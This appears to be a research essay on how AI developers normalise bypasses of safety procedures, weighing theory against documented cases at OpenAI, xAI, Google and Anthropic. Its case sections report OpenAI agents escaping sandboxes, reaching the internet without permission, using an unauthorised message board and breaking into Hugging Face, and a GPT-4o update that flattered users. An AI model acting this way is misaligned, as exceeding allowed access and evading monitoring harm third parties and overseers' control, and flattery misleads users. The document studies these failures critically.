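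Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. The sample also includes no organisations that avoided failure, so it is difficult to know whether the four mechanisms cause disasters.

Studying only disasters can't show whether production pressure is dangerous or just common. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run dangerous technology, 900 of them are under heavy production pressure, and three of those 900 have disasters while the other 100 organisations have none. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find production pressure every time. But the rate among the 900 is 1 in 300, and at that rate the other 100 would be expected to have only a third of a disaster between them, so it is no surprise that they had none. A better study would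 compare organisations that had disasters with organisations that worked under similar pressure for decades with few accidents, as some air traffic control centres have.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a systematic review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every one. This evidence is broader than three cases, but the review collected studies that applied the idea of normalized deviance, and researchers who set out to apply an idea usually find something it fits.

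They argue that AI developers are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing because mechanisms that appeared one at a time in the earlier cases appear together in AI. This doesn't match their own account of Challenger, in which schedule pressure combined with false assurance. They are more convincing when they say that AI developers are young and have few established safety standards to depart from. The shuttle's engineers at least knew that the O-rings weren't supposed to burn. If no one knows what a safe score on a biology evaluation is, whatever developers usually do tends to become the standard.

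Nobody has measured normalization inside an AI developer, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical and say that the evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. They mention the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but an accident alone doesn't show normalization. The equivalent of the O-ring evidence would be a series of smaller escapes that OpenAI noticed, explained and accepted. Overruled warnings would also fit the view, and The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports some from the months before the models escaped.

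They do suggest a way to test their view. Developers publish successive versions of their frontier safety frameworks, so researchers could record whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser and what had happened shortly before. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting, in which case the wording should also become more permissive over time. OpenAI's provision for adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system would be evidence of drift, particularly if later versions made it broader. The test would be difficult because rivals launch models and researchers publish safety findings almost every month, so most revisions will follow both.

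### How researchers measure security culture

Someone measuring drift as it happens could start with the organisation's security culture. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire in which staff say how far they agree with statements such as "My manager would delay a launch over a failed test" or "People here who report problems get thanked". They then average the answers for each team or company.

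A culture has to be shared, so researchers should check how closely colleagues agree before they treat the average of their answers as a fact about the team. Suppose ten people on one Larkspur team all answer 3 out of 5 to the statement about delaying a launch, while on another team five people answer 1 and five answer 5. Both teams average 3, but people on the second team disagree about their manager, or perhaps report to different managers.

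Questionnaires measure what people are willing to say about their employer. At a company that punishes critics, staff may give flattering answers, and the worst cultures could then get some of the best scores. Staff who answer honestly may also be wrong. If Vaughan is right, NASA's managers in 1985 would probably have told a researcher, sincerely, that they took safety very seriously.

Observation avoids some of these problems. A researcher can sit in on launch meetings, read old records (as Vaughan did with NASA's) or check how many people lock their screens. Useful measures at an AI developer would include how often a bad test result changed a launch date, how many written objections got a written answer, and how often reviewers approved a change within a minute of receiving it. But staff may behave better while someone is watching, and a researcher can't tell from a locked screen whether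 its owner cares about security or just wants privacy from colleagues.

In *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations*, a 1980 study of physical safety, the psychologist Dov Zohar gave workers in 20 Israeli industrial companies a 40-item questionnaire and asked safety inspectors to judge the companies' safety programmes. Companies with higher scores tended to have programmes that the inspectors thought more effective. Workers' opinion of how management regarded safety was one of the two most important parts of the score. This is better evidence than a survey in which the same people supply both the culture score and the outcome, but it doesn't show that attitudes came first. Workers may think well of managers because their factory has a good safety programme.

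### Evidence on managers and colleagues

Surveys of information security generally find that people follow the rules more when they think their managers and colleagues want them to. In *Encouraging Information Security Behaviors in Organizations* (2009), Herath and Rao surveyed 312 employees of 77 organisations. Employees were more inclined to comply if they thought people who mattered to them at work expected it, and if they thought their colleagues complied.

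These two beliefs can conflict. Everyone at Larkspur might say that evaluations are important while knowing that the last four launches went ahead without one. A new engineer would then have to decide whether to act on what her colleagues say or copy what they do.

Herath and Rao's sample averages about four people per organisation, which is too few to describe the culture of any of them. The survey measured each person's impression of their colleagues. People who cut corners may assume that others do too, partly because this makes them feel better about it, so the behaviour may cause the belief. People making the claim of normalcy, the excuse that everyone does it, would give the same survey answers as people whose organisation had taught them that bypass is normal.

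The size of the peer effect is also uncertain. Colleagues' disapproval seemed to matter about as much as formal penalties in Trang and Brendel's pooled studies, and seemed to matter more than penalties in Guo and Yuan's research. But it made no significant difference in the multinational company that Vance and colleagues studied.

Hu, Dinev and colleagues surveyed employees for *Managing Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies* (2012). Where top managers took part in security initiatives, employees thought better of the rules, felt more social pressure to follow them and felt more able to do so. Those beliefs accounted for the whole link between top managers' participation and employees' intention to comply. A chief executive who talks about security without changing any of these beliefs would therefore probably have little effect.

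Trinkle and colleagues' auditor experiment provides rare but fragile causal evidence. Students thought the violation was more likely when the auditor could blame a supervisor's order, so such an order seems to make rule-breaking easier to justify.

### How similar teams can end up with different habits

Peer norms can have large effects even when individuals hardly differ. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person joins in once enough others have done so.

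Imagine ten engineers at Larkspur who know about one another's launches. One will skip an evaluation whatever the others do. Another will skip one after seeing a single colleague do it, another after seeing two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see nine. The first engineer skips an evaluation, which persuades the second, those two persuade the third, and this continues until all ten have skipped one.

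Suppose an engineer who needs to see two colleagues skip the evaluation replaces the one who needs to see only one. The first engineer to skip it still does so, but nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two people do it first. The average number of colleagues an engineer needs to see rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but nine fewer people skip the evaluation.

The two groups differ by only one person, though an investigator who compared them might conclude that one was full of reckless people and the other of responsible ones. Real people are less mechanical, and nobody has measured such numbers at an AI developer. But the model makes it plausible that early, visible violations matter much more than later ones, and that a manager who quietly tolerates an early one may be setting the rule for everyone. By the same reasoning, some bad cultures may be easier to prevent than they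 look, though not necessarily easier to reverse. Once all ten engineers are skipping evaluations, persuading one to stop leaves nine who still skip them, which is enough to tempt even the most cautious engineer to do the same.

### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. That work probably gave him a better view than most of how the company's written rules related to its launches.

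Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take the care he thinks it needs to. A Chinese article on his resignation, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), says he wanted to discuss something deeper than particular rules or new laws. His account is close to Vaughan's view that good people at NASA followed their procedures and still made a terrible decision.

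He especially criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

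Iterative deployment is different from normalization, because a company that fixes each problem it finds is doing what NASA failed to do with the O-rings. But the approach relies on the early failures being small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. It may also teach staff that they can fix problems after the launch, which makes the excuse of postponement company policy. Fixing problems later is sensible for a chatbot that gives silly answers, but not for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

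Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of back-up and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without a crash. He also wanted researchers to develop a science of ensuring that models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. He thought the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

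Nuclear power and aviation are slightly awkward models, since two of the three disasters Barkett and colleagues discuss come from those industries. But both have had decades to learn from their accidents, and AI developers could apply those lessons before they have similar accidents themselves.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

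Constantin reports that OpenAI recently shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. A cancelled launch is better evidence of a company's culture than a statement, because it costs money and every employee can see it. Under the normalization theory, we would expect OpenAI to have launched the model anyway, at least if the pressure to launch had become overwhelming. But the cancellation came after months of public criticism, and one case can't show what OpenAI would do in a year with less criticism.

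OpenAI's leaders have also warned their own staff about excuses. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, but adds that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". He seems to recognise that a sound reason for speed could easily become an appeal to higher loyalties. If Hu and colleagues are right, the effect of such a warning will depend on whether it changes what engineers believe about the rules, and delaying a launch would probably change those beliefs more than a blog post would.

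Robinson's account also has weaknesses, because it is one man's testimony and he could describe only the colleagues and decisions he knew about. 爱范儿 mentions that some online commentators suggested people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much they have made from their shares. That information might help readers judge his motives, but it wouldn't affect whether he is right about the launches.

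Others had made similar complaints before him. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety research, left in 2024, he said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Barkett and colleagues propose collecting such accounts and placing them on a timeline with policy changes and competitors' launches. They think that agreement between independent accounts would support their theory. The accounts would be a biased sample, though, because people who are happy with a company's culture rarely resign and write about it. Later critics have also read the earlier ones, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

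### Speed or culture

In 2026, an OpenAI security engineer offered a different explanation, blaming how quickly the models' capabilities had grown and asking for a culture of reasonable paranoia. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* attributes a similar explanation to the company's president. If they are right, OpenAI's staff built their defences for a weaker model and were surprised by a stronger one, rather than gradually coming to accept a known danger.

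Robinson and the engineer both wanted the culture to change, but they differ on what was wrong with it. Robinson thinks the company is in too much of a hurry to be careful, while the engineer's account suggests that even careful people can be caught unprepared. A reasonably paranoid team would presumably plan for a model that is more capable than its tests indicate, and treat an odd result as a possible warning rather than a faulty test. The same habit might have helped NASA's engineers in 1981.

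A company that underestimates a model once has made an honest mistake. If it underestimates several in a row and keeps basing its safeguards on the same kind of estimate, that starts to look like normalization. So it would help to know what OpenAI predicted about each model before testing it, and whether it widened its safety margins after underestimating one.

Some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). This also gives Robinson's diagnosis some support, because if rapid progress were the whole explanation, staff should have had little to complain about while the models were still weak. But it doesn't settle the matter. Plenty of small technology companies have poor security, and a weakness that was fairly harmless in 2022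 may have become dangerous only because the models improved so quickly.

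## What is documented at AI developers

Most of what outsiders know about staff bypassing safety procedures at AI developers comes from leaks, court testimony and the companies' own admissions, and most of it concerns OpenAI. In many of the known cases it isn't clear that anyone broke a rule, because the company either had no rule or interpreted its rule differently from its critics.

### Complaints about OpenAI's security, 2022 to 2026

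Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI employees had complained about the company's security for years. The story, which AsiaOne also ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people familiar with the matter. They said staff took their concerns to the company's leaders and board, arguing that controls were so lax that a foreign government could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. For instance, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work.

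Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, though no manager gave this as a reason. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing AI leaders in general, so his remark doesn't show why OpenAI turned down any particular request.

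OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain the models' weights. If so, the open access exposed less than the complaints suggest. But one of Reuters' sources said that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which suggests it didn't think its defences were adequate.

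The people who read the shared code did not bypass a safety procedure, because OpenAI had given them access. The complaint is that the company should have had a stricter rule. Reuters' story opens with the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. That would be spying, a different problem from well-meaning staff breaking a rule to get their work done.

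### Warnings about monitoring, 2026

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a September 2026 New York Times report, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no new protections.

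Reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a recollection of a meeting. The claim that nothing changed comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to talk to the press. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary accompanying one version of The New York Times' article. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded bugs they reported, including some that let them read employees' internal messages.

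The executives seem to have refused a new safeguard rather than dropped an existing one. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. Under a strict definition, this may not be a bypass, though the distinction probably wouldn't matter to people whose computers the models attacked.

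The emails also make it harder to accept the chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI had simply underestimated the model. Two people had told executives in writing that the monitoring was inadequate, so leaving it that way was closer to a decision than to an oversight.

A release date is also a weaker excuse for an executive than for an engineer, because the executive or a colleague often chose the date.

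### Signals before the Hugging Face breach, 2026

OpenAI's own technical report, published in August 2026, shows that staff noticed something wrong well before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents were copies of AI models working on test tasks by themselves. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the early signals. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds the incident of 5 July, and *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) gives the later dates.

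| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an unauthorised message board | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The message board had an outage | OpenAI opened a security incident, but the activity continued |
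| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | An internal alert had arrived the day before | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day |

OpenAI concluded in hindsight that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. This does not establish what its rules required at the time. Letting the test run on 27 June was a bypass if the on-call staff knew of a rule requiring them to stop any test in which agents reached the internet without permission. If the rules left the decision to their judgment and they thought the activity was harmless, it was a mistake. The published accounts give no reason for their decision.

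The on-call staff may have been overloaded. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produces so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. On-call staff who see a constant stream of odd behaviour have to let most of it pass.

They may also have grown used to escapes. An OpenAI employee told *Time* magazine that "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." This is the closest recorded parallel to the damaged O-rings before Challenger, though people who try to patch every escape haven't accepted escapes as normal. OpenAI could also still stop a model when it chose to. By its own account, it had halted another internal deployment that escaped its sandbox the day before the Hugging Face incident became public.

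Outside investigators could help to settle this, but OpenAI limited what they could see. Jackson and Ford report that three researchers, from the organisations METR and Redwood Research, had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The on-call decision falls just inside that period, but May falls outside it, so the public has only OpenAI's word for what the internal team did or didn't do that month.

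### The Codex release and California's law, 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated High for hacking ability. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a model with that rating to have extra safeguards against acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

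OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that combined High hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its indirect tests suggested this model couldn't work independently for that long. It also said that the Safety Advisory Group agreed, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

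The allegation is stronger than a rumour because anyone can check it against the published framework. However, it comes from a campaigning organisation, and only a court could finally decide what the law required. OpenAI stated its reading openly, but a company that finds its own rule ambiguous in the week of a launch has an obvious reason to prefer the looser reading. OpenAI could have avoided this suspicion by clarifying the rule before it knew which model the rule would delay.

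### xAI's unreviewed prompt changes, 2025

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that at about 3:15 one morning someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had bypassed xAI's required code review. xAI didn't publish the person's name or motive.

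In a similar incident in February, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture.

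These cases most resemble the office research, because one employee apparently made a change that a colleague should have checked first. Developers rarely admit that someone bypassed a specific, existing procedure, as xAI did in the May case. But the admission suits the company, because a lone employee is a less embarrassing explanation than an order from above, and outsiders cannot tell which it was. Even if xAI's account is complete, one person could bypass its review process in the middle of the night, even though the company had already had a warning in February.

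A former engineer has sued xAI, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks of Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The lawsuit gives only one side's account and doesn't show that anybody skipped a procedure. If the claim is true, xAI's staff had good reason to keep quiet about any bypass they saw.

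### Testers overruled and hurried at OpenAI, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company said it had launched the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, and that this was "the wrong call".

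Companies rarely admit to overruling their own reviewers, and even more rarely publish the reason. The rules at the time didn't let testers' impressions block a launch, so the people who overruled the testers weren't breaking any. Their reason wasn't really an excuse either, since they had evidence that the update was good, but they gave it too much weight against evidence that was harder to measure.

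The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. They could both be right about the facts. Automation can reduce a week of a person's testing to an hour, but automated tests find only the problems that somebody has thought to test for.

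### Google's "experimental" label, 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, as Google calls its safety reports. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish such reports for all significant new models it released to the public. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that this was a limited, "experimental" release to get feedback, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said that Google had already tested the model for safety.

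By then Google had opened the model to everyone who used its free chatbot, so "limited" was a questionable description of the release. Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it lacked detail. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

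This is the clearest documented case of a model being exempted from a rule because of its label, and unusually, a named manager gave the reason. Google had also called earlier test versions "experimental", so it didn't invent the label to get around the promise. Google published the test results late, but if Doshi was right, it ran the tests on time.

OpenAI used a similar argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and a spokesperson said that it wasn't a frontier model. The argument was easier to defend in this case, because OpenAI was already selling models that were more capable in many respects. But the company again decided for itself whether its rule applied.

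### Anthropic's departures from its scaling policy, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of times in the previous year when it hadn't fully followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had been unclear about how to record changes to some provisional tests, and some evaluations had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk.

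The company deserves some credit for the list, because outsiders would probably never have found a three-day delay. The list doesn't show whether anyone knew at the time that they were departing from the policy, so readers can't tell bypasses from mistakes. The third item may be the most important, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer than it is.

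Anthropic has also changed its rules shortly before they would have applied. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It announced the change. Such theft is very difficult to defend against.

### History: GPT-4o's week of testing, 2024

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

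OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that it wasn't the best way to do them and said the company was rethinking its approach.

By its own account, OpenAI did all the steps, and the dispute is about how well anyone can do them in a week. The party invitation matters because fixing the date of the celebration left little room for a bad result. This is also the best real example of a deadline that testers had to meet but the people who set it could have moved.

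### History: Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, 2023

Two episodes from OpenAI's early years came up in the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. They are easy to confuse because both involve the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that was supposed to review risky releases before launch. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued over its conversion into a profit-making company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about the company's structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened in either episode.

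In 2023 OpenAI was preparing a new model, which *The New Yorker* has identified as GPT-4 Turbo, according to Gizmodo's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. When a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

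GPT-4 Turbo seems to have had a safety review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. But Molo was asking an expert on the governance of charities what would follow if this were true, and the expert's answer isn't evidence that it was. Murati was describing her own actions, and *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that she spoke under threat of perjury. Her testimony doesn't show how thorough the review was.

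This was at most an attempted bypass, and it failed because one executive, Murati, checked. It is less certain that Altman meant to deceive her. He might have misunderstood Kwon, or remembered a loose remark as a formal opinion. Murati could testify only that the two men's statements differed.

OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, included the dispute in a 52-page memo to the board in 2023, but the memo doesn't independently confirm Murati's account. According to the blog post *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), all his screenshots about the dispute came from Murati, and he never spoke to Kwon. Murati now runs a rival company, which gives sceptics a reason to doubt her. However, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her testimony that in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she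 seems unlikely to have invented the story to get rid of him.

### History: GPT-4 in India, 2022

In the other episode, which involved an earlier model, the review did in fact not take place in time. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, gave some users in India a version of GPT-4 through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In 2024 a Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, then confirmed that some of them used an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. A company's admission after a denial is about as strong as any evidence available in this field.

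Nobody has given a public reason for skipping the review. OpenAI's leaders also seem to have shown little interest afterwards. *The New Yorker*, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, reports that Altman briefed OpenAI's board for many hours without mentioning India, and that one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it only when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI.

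Campbell objected because, as TechCrunch reported, OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she didn't think the model itself was very dangerous. If Granovetter's model resembles real life, she was right to worry about a visible early violation, even a harmless one. She wasn't simply hostile to OpenAI, since she conceded under questioning from its lawyers that, in her speculative opinion, it was more careful than xAI.

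The board also had trouble finding out what its safety reviewers had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that winter that a joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's broader complaint that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. Toner voted to dismiss him in 2023, so she is not a neutral source. But if she is right, the directors could hardly have punished a bypass, because they were relying on the chief executive to tell them whether one had happened.

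### The reasons people gave

The table includes only cases in which somebody gave a reason or claimed to know one. It therefore excludes the India case, xAI's change in May 2025 and the on-call decision of 27 June.

| Case | Reason, and who gave it | Form of bypass | Neutralization technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security, 2022–2026 | Keeping pace with rivals (employees' impression of management) | None, since OpenAI had no stricter rule | Appeal to higher loyalties, if managers thought others would suffer if a rival won |
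| Monitoring warnings, 2026 | Models had to come out on time (OpenAI executives) | Unclear, since they may only have refused a new safeguard | Defence of necessity |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | The rule is ambiguous and doesn't cover this model (OpenAI) | Relabelling, if the critics are right | None of the classic ones |
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | The employee thought it would help (an xAI co-founder) | Skipped approval, if xAI required one | Perhaps an appeal to higher loyalties |
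| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Tests and trial users favoured it (OpenAI) | Overruling testers, who had no veto | None, because this was real evidence |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Evaluations have become more efficient (OpenAI) | Shortening | Denial of injury, if the tests in fact got worse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | The release is experimental and the card will follow (Google) | Relabelling | Postponement |
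| GPT-4.1, 2025 | It isn't a frontier model (OpenAI) | Relabelling, if it was one | None of the classic ones |
| Late evaluations, 2024 | The risk was minimal (Anthropic, afterwards) | Unclear, possibly a mistake | Resembles denial of injury, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | The launch date (safety staff, about their leaders) | Shortening | Defence of necessity |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | The lawyers say it needs no review (Altman, according to Murati) | Attempted skipping | None, because this was a claim about the facts |

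In four of the 11 cases, the justification was that the rule didn't apply to the model (GPT-5.3-Codex, an experimental Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo). People who say this claim they broke no rule, so they see nothing to excuse. Siponen and Vance's survey didn't ask about this kind of reason, so its results are little help in understanding what may be the most common justification at AI developers. Kaptein and van Helvoort's longer list comes closer to covering it, with groups for distorting the facts and for arguing that a rule doesn't settle the matter.

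The table mostly lists what companies told reporters or what managers told their staff, so it can't show what anyone privately thought. An executive who cites a release date may believe there is no alternative, or may just want to end the conversation.

### Who overruled whom

Staff bypassed their managers in only two cases, both at xAI. Managers overruled or rushed their staff in six, all at OpenAI: the security complaints, the monitoring warnings, the flattering update, the shorter tests of 2025, GPT-4o's week of testing and, if Murati is right, the attempt to skip GPT-4 Turbo's review. In the remaining cases, either the company as a whole made the decision or nobody is known to have objected beforehand.

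Among the documented cases, the only ones in which a company has admitted missing a step that its own procedures required are xAI's change of May 2025, the tests in India and Anthropic's late evaluations. None of these is known to involve a manager overruling an employee. The managers at OpenAI mostly had the authority to do what they did, or say that they completed every step.

Even so, the record as a whole is evidence against the idea that bypassing is mainly the work of wayward employees. It especially weakens the case for deterrence within the company. In the six OpenAI cases, the people who could have punished a bypass were the ones who wanted to go faster, so heavier penalties for engineers would have changed nothing.

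The workload view explains these cases better. The testers who had a week for GPT-4o were short of time, and OpenAI's safety researchers seem to have been short of computing power. The company had promised its long-term safety team 20 per cent of its computing power, but four people who worked on or with the team told *The New Yorker* that it got between 1 and 2 per cent. When the team's leader, Jan Leike, complained, Murati told him that the promise had never been realistic, according to the passages that thezvi quotes. OpenAI disputes the claim that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. The workload view explains why the testers hurried, but it doesn't explain the shortages themselves, which came from leaders' decisions.

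The organisational explanation fits best, though Vaughan's version of it doesn't fit exactly. At OpenAI, employees reported a danger in writing, and executives responded with a schedule. That looks more like people choosing speed over safety after weighing the two, which is the explanation Vaughan rejected for Challenger. The gradual acceptance she described may have played a part in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue.

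### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

The count of six to two depends heavily on how cases become public. Employees whose managers overrule them have a grievance, some emails and perhaps a contact in the press, whereas engineers who quietly skip a test have good reason to say nothing, and their company may never notice. xAI's two cases became public only because users saw the results.

The public record is good evidence that managers at AI developers sometimes overrule staff about safety, but poor evidence that this is the usual way procedures fail, because nobody knows what share of each group's bypasses outsiders hear about. The record contains two bypasses by staff and six by managers. It would look the same if staff had really committed 80 bypasses and managers 20, and outsiders had heard about 1 in 40 of those by staff and 3 in 10 of those by managers.

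The same problem affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI dominates the record partly because of what it did, but also because its former executives testified under oath at a trial and many of its safety staff have left and talked. Musk's lawyers chose which episodes to raise at the trial, and they had no reason to ask about xAI. A company can also give staff a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

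Anthropic's lapses look minor, but Anthropic compiled the list itself. Disclosing them also makes it look worse than a company that finds the same lapses and keeps them private, because only the company that discloses them appears in the table. Meta and the Chinese developers don't appear in it. They may follow their procedures scrupulously, or they may have fewer procedures to break and fewer former employees willing to describe violations.

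## Whether excuses cause violations, and whether office studies apply to AI staff

When two OpenAI employees warned that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly, executives replied that the tests had to finish in time for the release. The release date may have been why nothing changed, or the executives may have already decided for other reasons and mentioned the date because it sounded better. Researchers who study office workers face the same uncertainty about nearly every excuse they record.

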